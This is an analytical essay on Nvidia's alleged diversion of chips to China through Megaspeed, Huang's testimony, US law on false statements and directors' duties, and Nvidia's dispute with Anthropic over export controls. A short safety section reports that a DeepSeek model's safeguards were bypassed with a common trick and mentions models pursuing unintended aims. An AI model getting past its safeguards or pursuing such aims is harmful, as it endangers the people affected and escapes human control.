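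Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had told US officials Megaspeed bought 50,000 fewer chips through hardware partners than it actually did. The partners may have sent Nvidia incomplete figures. Even so, this error is more serious than anything Huang said on television, because investigators needed the number to work out how many chips were missing. Fifty thousand chips would be worth more than $2 billion at the GB300's price of about $45,000 each, though older models cost less.

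Four days before Huang's House interview, more concrete evidence of possible diversion emerged in loan documents that Bloomberg reviewed. They showed Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Sending such chips to China requires a licence. One Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, identified by serial number, as security for a loan of about $14 million. A second company had described another Blackwell server at the same site.

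*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Shuoyao says its dealings with Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". A borrower can exaggerate its collateral, but a serial number traced to a real manufacturer is good evidence that the rack exists and is where the borrower says. It is weaker evidence against Megaspeed, because the documents do not show who brought the rack to China.

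### Huang's testimony

Two House committees questioned Huang under oath for about eleven hours on 1 December 2026. In his prepared statement, he said that Nvidia had complied with export law and that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang had agreed by the end of the day that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The Republicans gave much the same account, which makes it more reliable than either party's alone.

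In his written statement to the Senate two days later, Huang said instead that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that recent reports had raised further questions. He was now describing only what he had thought at the time, whereas he had told the House what Megaspeed had done. The new wording was more honest given what the newspapers had published, but the Shanghai report was already four days old when he made the House statement.

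According to the majority's summary, he told the House investigators that he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made, or why it had stopped selling. At the Senate hearing, he said Nvidia had stopped because Megaspeed's staff were evasive during its inspections. He may have refreshed his memory overnight, but Teter reportedly told a White House official in the summer of 2026 that the reason was the bad publicity around Alice Huang. Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in the region and the concern was possible smuggling, so Nvidia ought to know why it stopped selling.

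The committees published the full transcript on 4 December. Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). That is about once every two and a half minutes. These answers are partly excusable, because lawyers tell witnesses not to guess and the chief executive of a company this size will not know most customers' orders. The gaps about Megaspeed are harder to excuse, because he had almost four weeks to prepare for questions about it.

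### Wilful blindness

The two chairmen accused Huang of "willful blindness to his role in our national security", using a legal term loosely. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The law then treats them as knowing the fact. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough.

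The published evidence partly meets the first condition. In 2025 Jensen Huang met Alice Huang, two senior Nvidia executives and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation of her, according to the House majority's account of Teter's testimony. He almost certainly left that meeting knowing there was something to look into. He told the Senate that he had only recently learned of the alleged link to Chinese intelligence, from a newspaper. That may well be true, but he could have asked where the chips were without suspecting espionage.

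There is less evidence of deliberate steps to avoid learning. The majority reports that Huang routinely deletes his messages, which may make his account harder to check, but many people do this for ordinary reasons. Teter did ask BIS enforcement officials about the investigation, and they replied that it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an open case. The motive for asking is in doubt, because Teter told the House that one "must consider the possibility" that Huang wanted the inquiry as a favour to Alice Huang. Still, a company that asks investigators what they know is not obviously trying to stay ignorant.

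Nvidia's standards look more like negligence. Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. At the price of Megaspeed's imports, 50 chips would be worth about $2.2 million. One gap that size might be a clerical error, but a smuggler could hide many chips across several such gaps.

The government deserves some of the blame. Nvidia points out that BIS never sent it an "is informed" letter, which would have formally notified it that it needed a licence to supply Megaspeed. Meeks has asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia of its concerns. If officials suspected Megaspeed from 2024 and let Nvidia keep supplying it, Nvidia had less reason to stop on its own. But the records request of May 2025 gave Nvidia a plain warning. Prosecutors have so far subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia’s Tim Teter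 faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*).

### What the law punishes

*6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026) quotes Huang telling the Senate that his past statements were truthful. Senator Warren says he lied to the public and investors, and perhaps to regulators. American law treats lies to these three groups very differently.

It is a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to federal officials, even when not under oath. The count of Megaspeed's chips was a statement to officials, so this law could apply if someone at Nvidia knew the count was wrong, but not if the error was an honest mistake.

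Lying under oath is perjury, but the courts define perjury narrowly. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a businessman was asked about a Swiss bank account he had once held, and replied only that his company had had one. The Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness meant it to mislead, because the questioner can ask again. Phrases such as "to the best of my knowledge" protect a witness further, since a prosecutor has to prove what the witness knew.

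Investors get more protection against half-truths. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids companies to make false statements of material fact or to leave out facts needed to keep their statements from misleading. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. Congress has limited companies' liability for forecasts if they warn of what could go wrong.

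In 2022 Nvidia paid the SEC $5.5 million to settle charges under the same law that it had failed to tell investors how much cryptocurrency mining had contributed to its sales of gaming chips. It did not admit or deny the findings. Warren's accusation would be harder to prove, because it would require showing that Huang's statements on smuggling or China mattered to investors, and that he knew they were misleading or was reckless about whether they were.

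Almost no law stops a company from misleading the public about a policy it opposes. Huang's denial in Taipei was probably lawful unless it misled investors, although it affected the debate most. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act that month, and lawmakers deciding whether to track chips had to judge whether anyone was smuggling them. Nvidia could have corrected the denial in August 2025, when prosecutors announced the California case, and still argued that tracking was the wrong remedy. Huang conceded the point under oath in December 2026, more than eighteen months after he had denied it.

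## The dispute between Nvidia and Anthropic over chip controls and AI safety

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, is the best-known corporate supporter of chip export controls. Nvidia opposes most of what Anthropic asks for, although it supplies Anthropic with chips and has agreed to invest in it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the controls partly on grounds of AI safety. But they mainly protect America's lead over China and do much less to keep AI systems under human control, so opposing them mostly does not amount to opposing AI safety.

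### The quarrel since 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at lower cost. Many people concluded that the controls had failed, but Amodei argued that they had become more important. That April Anthropic asked the government to tighten the AI Diffusion Rule, which Nvidia wanted withdrawn. It proposed letting buyers in middle-tier countries have fewer chips without a licence, ranking countries by their security and smuggling risk, and giving enforcement agencies more money, according to TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!*

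Anthropic also wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales", Fortune reported. Customs officers in mainland China and Hong Kong had caught smugglers using both methods, though with ordinary processors and graphics cards, not data-centre systems. Nvidia also said that America could not win in AI by manipulating regulators. Amodei answered in September that Anthropic wanted restrictions at every layer of the technology and was not trying to manipulate the chip market, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025).

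In Paris in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of believing AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. After Trump approved H200 sales to China, Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). This was a bad comparison, because nuclear weapons have no civil use and most H200s would probably run shopping sites and chatbots. Uranium enrichment equipment would have been a fairer comparison, because it can be used to make fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

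The two men also met at the White House, where Huang pressed Amodei over his warnings about AI and led a push to rename the technology "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*). BIS used the new name in the title of its November announcement on remote access.

### What each company stands to gain

Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, but Nvidia has so far earned little of that under the new licences. H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its financial year because Chinese restrictions kept it from selling all the H200s it had licences for. Its lobbying therefore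 makes most sense as a bid for future sales.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that offer cheap or free models and would be weaker without American chips. It also needs large numbers of chips, and may get them sooner if Nvidia cannot sell them in China. In July 2026, critics accused Anthropic of wanting the government to ban Chinese open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, to protect its business. The accusation came as 77 firms signed a letter supporting such models, according to PPC Land.

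Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's motives are not purely commercial. In his reply to the critics, which Anthropic published, Amodei opposed the ban and acknowledged that it would have shielded American AI companies from competition. Anthropic also refuses to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies, which Amodei says has cost it revenue.

Anthropic spends heavily on politics too. *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (Sleepy, 2026), a Chinese commentary hostile to the company, reports that it gave $40 million this year to a non-profit in the Public First network, which also campaigns for AI safety laws. That is eight times what Nvidia reported spending on federal lobbying in 2025, though political donations and lobbying are different kinds of spending. A political committee in the same network spent more than $260,000 to help re-elect Senator Pete Ricketts. In December 2025, Ricketts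 chaired a hearing at which Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, asked Congress to keep chips like the H200 out of China. Two days later, Ricketts and a Democratic colleague introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have frozen the existing limits for 30 months.

Sleepy presents all this as a five-year siege of Nvidia by an Anthropic faction, many of whose members had worked on technology policy under President Biden. The connections are real, and readers of Anthropic's arguments should know about them, but people who believe in a policy also tend to work together on it. Ricketts also introduced his bill before the committee spent money on him this year, so the spending looks more like support for an ally than payment for the bill.

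The two companies also depend on each other. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. Ten months later Anthropic was in talks to make Nvidia a leading investor in its initial public offering, according to Insider Monkey's *Nvidia’s Anthropic Investment*. When Huang resigned, Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO just got harder after Jensen Huang’s dramatic exit* that the offering had become more difficult. When he came back, Olson (2026) argued in *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic* that his return would hurt Anthropic too.

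Amodei was thus criticising one of his own investors when he objected to the H200 sales, as eWEEK's *Davos 2026* (2026) pointed out. That makes it more likely that he meant it. He was also better placed than most of Nvidia's customers to risk angering the company, since Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well.

### The argument from computing power

The safety case for chip controls has four steps:

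1. Developers need very large amounts of computing power to build the most capable AI models.
2. The United States and its allies can limit how much of it Chinese developers get.
3. With less computing power, those developers will build dangerous systems later, or not at all.
4. A company that opposes the limits therefore makes a catastrophe more likely.

Chinese developers provide some of the best evidence that computing power matters. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years at under 20%. He said his team had little computing power to spare for research. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge".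 Such people have a reason to complain because they want more chips, but they are more believable because they were contradicting their own government, which maintains that the controls are futile.

The size of the gap between American and Chinese models is harder to interpret. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American models were at least several months ahead. Lawfare calls the controls a "cautionary tale" because the gap narrowed during three years of restrictions. It also reports that Chinese open-weights models rose from under 2% of traffic to about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. That rise mostly reflects price, since a developer may choose a slightly worse model that costs a tenth as much. The narrowing gap is better evidence against the controls, though nobody knows how large the gap would have been without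 them.

Gains in efficiency also limit what the controls can achieve. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Anthropic cites a study which found that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. A developer with one-eleventh of the computing power needs about three and a half halvings to match today's best model, because 2 to the power of 3.5 is about 11. That takes about 28 months, or less if the developer also gets more chips in the meantime. On these rough figures, controls can delay a developer in China by a couple of years at most, which is close to the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

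Scarcity may also push Chinese developers to find efficient methods sooner. But American developers can adopt any method a Chinese company publishes, and they have more chips to use it on. Anthropic adds that finding new methods takes many experiments, which also need chips.

### Ways around the controls

If tight controls could produce a lead of one to two years and the actual lead is several months, the controls must have gaps. Smuggling is one and rented computing is another. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on controlled American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, according to press reports cited by Anthropic. This was legal at the time, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 only partly stops it.

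Chinese developers also copy American models directly. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers, which takes far less computing power than training from scratch. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such answers. Anthropic would gain commercially from a crackdown, but its explanation is plausible, because distillation helps a developer stay close behind the leading models but does little to help it overtake them.

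These leaks weaken a common argument against the controls. If Chinese companies came close to the frontier by using American chips and models, their success does not show that they can do without them, though it does show that controls on chip sales alone stop much less than supporters once expected. A chipmaker could fairly object that it is giving up sales for a limited gain. A supporter could answer that officials should close the gaps, but Nvidia has lobbied against some of the bills that would do that.

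### Three meanings of safety

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He also worries that people will misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will pursue aims their makers did not intend. In the statement on open-weights models published by Anthropic, he calls chip controls the most direct way to deal with the authoritarian threat, but says they help only indirectly with misuse and unintended aims. To address those, he wants the government to require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model before release.

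People use "safety" for all of these aims, but chip controls do not serve them equally:

| Aim | What chip controls can do | What they don't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI systems under human control | delay the most powerful Chinese systems and give American developers time for tests | American developers, who can buy the same chips |
| Prevent misuse, for example to make biological weapons | delay powerful models with weak safeguards | models already released, and misuse of American ones |
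| Keep a national lead | slow down Chinese developers and the armed forces that use their models | the copying of American models |

The evidence on misuse is the strongest reason to think that the controls do more than protect a lead. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's AI testing centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Delaying such models gives defenders more time to prepare, which could save many lives if they need to develop a vaccine against a virus, but it does not make the developers more careful.

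The case for chip controls is weakest when the aim is to prevent loss of control over AI, because the controls do not restrict American companies, which build the most capable systems. A lead over China helps only if American developers use some of it to slow down and test, and they are also racing each other. Mandatory testing could make them use the lead this way, which is one reason it matters more than chip controls for this danger.

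Politicians who support chip controls don't necessarily share Anthropic's other concerns. According to Hendrix's transcript of the December hearing, Senator Warren said she wanted to rein in AI development, but that Americans, whatever they thought of regulation, would oppose letting the Chinese military use American AI.

### How controls could make AI more dangerous

Anthropic argues that a close race tempts companies to release models without proper testing and governments to avoid regulating them. This is probably true, but a government that is cut off and falling behind may also rush. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. A Chinese analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic cites the remark to show the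 value of being ahead, but it also shows how one country's lead can frighten another into taking risks.

The controls may also strengthen China's chip industry. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, points to the $47 billion fund that Beijing launched in May 2024 to make China self-sufficient in semiconductors. Beijing's drive began before the controls, but the 2024 fund was larger than either of the two before it, so the controls may well have added to Beijing's determination. The effort has not yet produced enough chips to matter. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output, measured in computing power, will fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027. This is largely because China cannot buy the best chipmaking machines, so someone who accepts Mueller's argument about chips could still want to keep the controls on machines.

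Mueller also warns that officials cannot control computing power without also controlling more and more of the digital economy. Events since 2022 support him, as BIS began with chips and chipmaking machines and has since turned to AI models and rented computing as well.

A supplier that stops selling also gives up influence over its customers. If Chinese developers depended on American chips, Washington could make sales conditional on safety tests. In AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), the financier Louis-Vincent Gave compared this strategy to a drug dealer's, because the United States would first hook China and then have power over it. Washington has this influence only if it is willing to cut off supply, so the argument supports using controls at the right moment rather than abandoning them. So far, Washington has not used this influence for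 safety. BIS's conditions for H200 sales cover supply, diversion and military use, but do not require buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

Amodei rejects the strategy. He argues that China will build its own chips regardless, and that American sales only help it until then. Beijing's decision to restrict H200 imports suggests that he is right about its intentions.

Controls could also damage cooperation, which even Amodei thinks is necessary. In the July statement he writes that safety testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government, and that Beijing might agree to limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons. Anthropic argues that such talks go best when America is far ahead. There is some reason to doubt this, since the Soviet Union signed its first treaty limiting strategic weapons with the United States in 1972, after it had roughly caught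 up. A country that is far behind may see proposed safety rules as an attempt to keep it behind.

Together, these objections make a respectable safety case against some chip controls. I give more weight to the loss of cooperation than to Huawei's growth, because estimates of Huawei's output are public and so far reassuring, but nobody has measured how much the controls have damaged trust.

### Huang's case to Congress

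In his statement to Congress on 1 December 2026, Huang argued that restricting American suppliers gives Huawei a protected home market, where it can build up its scale, technology and standards. He warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a world leader. He also accepted limits, writing that national security must set the boundaries and that within them America is stronger when its companies compete and win. Global Times' *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026) reports that he acknowledged not every sale should go ahead and called open-source models important to American leadership.

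The comparison with 5G supports him less than it seems to. Huawei became a world leader while it could buy American components freely, and it struggled after Washington cut off that supply in 2019 and 2020. The United States also had no large maker of mobile network equipment, whereas it has the leading maker of AI chips.

Huang's point about a protected market is better, but Beijing does much of the protecting by restricting H200 imports. Even if Washington dropped every control, Beijing would still steer buyers towards Huawei. Huang could reply that Beijing does this partly because Washington has shown that it may cut off supply at any time. That may be true, but Washington cannot easily undo it by selling more chips now.

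His case is strongest outside China, where customers who cannot get American chips may turn to Huawei, as critics of the Diffusion Rule's caps warned. That risk has little bearing on whether Nvidia should sell H200s to Chinese companies such as Tencent.

### Objections from China and other countries

Chinese critics object to the aim of the controls as well as their effects. Hu and Liu (2026), in *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings*, describe them as part of a wider effort to preserve American superiority and hold back China's progress in AI. Global Times objects to Huang's position nearly as much as to his opponents', because he too wants America to get the best chips first and to have the most of them. Both articles come from a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the matter, but their description of the aim is largely accurate, since American politicians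 openly say they want to win.

The complaint about fairness is serious. Most people in China who would benefit from better AI, such as hospital patients, have no part in what the Chinese army does. Amodei believes AI will greatly improve human life, and Schneider asked him in February 2025 how this fits with denying chips to a country of 1.4 billion people. A defender of the controls can answer that Chinese companies cannot credibly promise to keep their technology from the army, so no rule could get chips only to hospitals. This answer would justify depriving innocent people only if the danger is grave and the controls reduce it.

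Other countries have their own grievances. In a policy essay of June 2026, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries, and he supported the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills as a first step. The coalition would try to make staying outside less and less attractive. The Decoder compared the plan to a Cold War playbook. A country such as India or Brazil would have to adopt rules written largely in Washington or go without the chips. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered countries without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks in return. Amodei offers members a share of AI's benefits and hopes that the whole world will eventually join, but American export controls contain no such promise.

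Membership might not protect a country from Washington either. The Commerce Department's order that cut Canadians and other foreigners off from Anthropic's models came the day after Amodei published his essay, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

### Opposing a control and opposing safety

Opponents of the controls are not necessarily to blame for making the world more dangerous, even if the controls reduce some dangers. A company might oppose a control because it expects the control to do harm. Nvidia raised this kind of objection to remote shut-offs, which could disable a hospital's computers if they were hacked or faulty. A company that has honestly examined such a risk does nothing wrong by speaking up, even if it turns out to be mistaken.

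In its campaign for sales to China, Nvidia has mostly talked about markets and American leadership. The arguments that controls may intensify the AI race or damage cooperation on safety come mainly from others. If those arguments are right, Nvidia's lobbying did less harm than its critics think, or even some good. But Nvidia can't claim credit for reasons it did not act on, just as a driver who runs a red light is no less reckless because the road turned out to be empty.

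A company may seek revenue and argue for its own interests, but it owes the people it might endanger a serious look at the risks first. Huang admitted that he was not familiar with the military uses of Nvidia's technology, which suggests that he had not seriously examined the risks before he lobbied for the H200.

Nvidia accepts that some sales should not happen, runs tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, and gives developers free software for limiting what a chatbot will say. This is better than the worst position, which would be to oppose every control and offer no other safeguard, because the company would then keep the profit and leave the danger to everyone else. But Fleet Intelligence deals with where chips are, and the chatbot software works only if the developer wants to use it. Neither would stop a licensed buyer in China from training a model that helps people make biological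 weapons.

For that case, Nvidia could have asked BIS to require large Chinese buyers to test their models for such abilities, and still have sold them the chips. Anthropic took a similar approach to open-weights models in July, when Amodei opposed a ban and instead proposed mandatory tests that Anthropic would also have to pass.

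## Duty to shareholders as a defence

Nvidia's directors manage other people's money. If the law allows a sale to China, or a campaign to keep such sales legal, forgoing it costs shareholders money they never agreed to give up. This is a fair answer to the charge that Nvidia should have been more generous, but a weak answer to the charge that it wronged people. American courts let directors sell and lobby within the law, but they give directors almost as much freedom to choose not to.

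### What the Chinese market is worth

Many of Nvidia's owners are ordinary savers whose pension and index funds hold its shares. They did not hire Jensen Huang to pursue his own foreign policy through the company. In August 2025 he told investors that he estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion and that it might grow by about 50% a year. Nvidia's lobbying budget is tiny by comparison, so a campaign with even a small chance of opening that market looks like a good investment for the owners.

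Nvidia's annual reports give a more modest picture of what China has actually brought in:

| Financial year, ending in January | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

These figures are based on customers' billing addresses and include gaming cards, so they are only a rough guide to AI chip sales. They show that Nvidia's revenue from China more than doubled during the first years of the controls, while China's share of Nvidia's total revenue halved because sales elsewhere grew faster.

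Nvidia's revenue is about $463 billion a year, at the rate of the quarter that ended in October 2026. Sales of $25 billion in China, half of Huang's figure, would add about 5% to that, before the US government took its 25% share. Some of those chips would also use factory capacity that Nvidia could have used for other customers. The sum is large enough for directors to care about, but Nvidia's shareholders would do very well without it.

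### What Delaware law asks of directors

Nvidia is based in California but incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs its directors' duties. The directors are fiduciaries, people entrusted with managing something for others. Their duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and their duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that they did both and honestly believed the decision was good for the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut that presumption, the court does not consider whether the decision was wise.

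Two famous cases seem to require more. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends and said he wanted to share his success with workers and car buyers. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a business exists primarily for its stockholders' profit and made the company pay out about $19 million. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), two men who controlled Craigslist set up a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect the site's public-service culture. A Delaware court struck it down because they admitted they were not trying to increase the company's value.

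Both sets of directors lost largely because of what they said about their aims. The Michigan court still let Ford build the enormous plant he wanted, reasoning that judges are not business experts. Directors who give a business reason for restraint nearly always win. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs sued because the team's president refused to install lights for night games. An Illinois court dismissed the case, reasoning that the directors might have worried about the effect on the neighbourhood and so on the value of the ballpark. When the pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling cigarettes in 2014, it gave up about $2 billion a year in lawful sales and explained that tobacco did not fit a health-care business.

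Nvidia's directors could easily have justified restraint as being in shareholders' interests. A supplier that holds back from doubtful sales is less likely to provoke Congress into a ban, or to be left with stock it can't ship, as happened with the H20. The board has since stated the main premise of this argument, calling US national and economic security "paramount to the interests of NVIDIA and its shareholders" in its statement of 8 November 2026.

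The same freedom covers lobbying. Delaware law lets directors pay for a campaign against the Chip Security Act if they think it will help the company, but does not require them to. A board that wanted to put safety ahead of profit openly could also ask shareholders to turn the company into a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

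### Lawbreaking and oversight

Delaware law does not let directors break other laws to make money. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The company already had a long record of safety violations. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), the Delaware judge Leo Strine wrote that a director cannot be loyal to a company by knowingly making it break the law for profit. A board therefore can't treat fines as a business cost, even when the profit would exceed them. Nvidia's redesigned chips were legal, so this rule does not apply to them. But if an executive knew that a customer was diverting chips to China, the shareholders' gain would not excuse supplying that customer.

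Directors also have a duty of oversight. *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026) applies the *Caremark* doctrine to Nvidia. Under this doctrine, named after a 1996 Delaware decision, directors are disloyal if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the risks central to the business, or consciously ignore warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court revived a suit against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no system for overseeing food safety before contaminated ice cream killed three people. Boeing's directors had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes, and the suit against them settled for $237.5 million.

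Export controls are as central to Nvidia as food safety is to an ice cream maker. The company has needed licences for its best chips since August 2022, yet its board had no dedicated committee for export controls until November 2026. Nvidia did have compliance staff, who may have reported to another board committee. If they did, a *Caremark* claim would be much harder.

The directors also had warnings. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that officials were investigating Megaspeed, and in May 2026 the investment firm Culper Research alleged "uncomfortably close ties" between Jensen and Alice Huang. Culper had bet that Nvidia's shares would fall, so the directors had reason to be sceptical, but they could have asked Jensen Huang. Sonnenfeld and Tian want to know who carried out the review that cleared Megaspeed and whether it went to independent directors or only to management. Shareholders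 may be able to find out, because Delaware law lets them inspect board minutes if they have a proper purpose.

*Caremark* claims are still hard to win, because plaintiffs must show bad faith, not just carelessness. The doctrine also protects the company rather than the people its products might hurt. A board that carefully monitors the company's compliance with weak rules satisfies *Caremark*, even if the company's lobbyists helped weaken those rules.

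The duty also applies to executives. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers must watch for warning signs in their own areas. Tim Teter's area, as Nvidia's general counsel, included export compliance.

### The board in November 2026

On 8 November the board opened an inquiry into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, and said it had confidence in him. Two days later, according to Nvidia, its independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm to investigate. On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned. Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over temporarily, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair.

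According to *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Jones told investors on 17 November that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later, the board voted unanimously to bring him back. Nvidia explained that the directors were satisfied with his candour and that senior US officials had reassured them that he posed no security risk.

Shareholders had good financial reasons to welcome Jensen Huang back. Nvidia's shares were up about 34% by midday, and the S&P 500 rose 5% (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The investment executive Dan Ives said that the board had no choice. But the same board had accepted Huang's resignation less than two weeks earlier. The business judgment rule would probably protect both decisions, so the directors can't claim that their duty to shareholders forced them to make either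 one.

The way the board decided is harder to defend. It hired investigators to establish the facts, then settled the most important question before they had reported. Asking officials about espionage was sensible, because they understand it better than directors do. But the president had publicly asked for Huang's return, and his administration collects a share of Nvidia's sales to China, so the administration had some stake in the assurance it gave.

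In the Associated Press' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026), Peter Cohan of Babson College argues that giving in to Trump endangers the company, because Huang has learned that he can do as he likes. Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School says that directors stop being independent after about eight years. Jones joined Nvidia's board in 1993. Stock exchange rules do not disqualify him for long service, and his knowledge of the company may help him notice sooner when an executive is hiding something. But working with Huang for 33 years also makes it harder for Jones to dismiss him.

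The new committee is a real improvement. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and Stephen Neal and John Dabiri are members. Nvidia says the committee will meet at least quarterly, partly without management, and that the company's national security and trade compliance teams will report directly to it as well as to the chief executive. Direct reporting matters because the chief executive's own relationship with a customer was part of the problem.

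The new compliance chief will report to both Huang and the board, although the board at first mentioned reporting only to one of its committees. This arrangement is common, but it gives Huang some power over the person who may have to investigate him.

The directors on the new committee could find out where every chip went without asking whether Nvidia should have opposed a bill to track chips. The announcement of the committee does not mention lobbying. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump said Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of its compliance with export controls, but Nvidia has described its inquiry more narrowly, as one into a foreign intelligence effort against Huang.

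### What investors have asked for

The shareholder suits that followed the scandal make nearly the opposite complaint to the one we might expect if holding back betrayed Nvidia's owners, which would be about lost sales. Steve Schnipper, a shareholder, sued Huang, Kress and the current and former directors on 18 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026), he alleges that Nvidia's filings misled shareholders between October 2025 and November 2026, and his case centres on the company's connection with Megaspeed. He brought it as a derivative suit, meaning that he is suing on Nvidia's behalf and any damages would go to the company. He also wants changes to how Nvidia is run.

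Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* describes an investor's claim that directors and executives made $2 billion in insider trades while ignoring red flags. In a different kind of case, a proposed class action, investors seek compensation for their own losses. The class covers people who bought Nvidia securities between 19 December 2024 and 12 November 2026 (Levine, 2026, *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)*). Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Over CEO's Fling With Suspected Spy* summarises one investor's claim that Nvidia misled the market about national security concerns and the risk to its reputation. The Securities and Exchange Commission has also reportedly opened a civil inquiry into Nvidia's disclosures.

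None of these allegations is proven, and lawyers routinely file such suits after a share price falls. But the fall shows how much shareholders had at stake. On 9 November, the first trading day after Huang's admission, the shares lost $7.97 each, or about $190 billion across roughly 24 billion shares. That is nearly four times Huang's estimate of the Chinese market's annual value. Investors may mostly have feared losing Huang, so the loss doesn't measure the cost of poor oversight. Even so, a board that cared only about shareholders would have had enough reason to ask about Megaspeed earlier.

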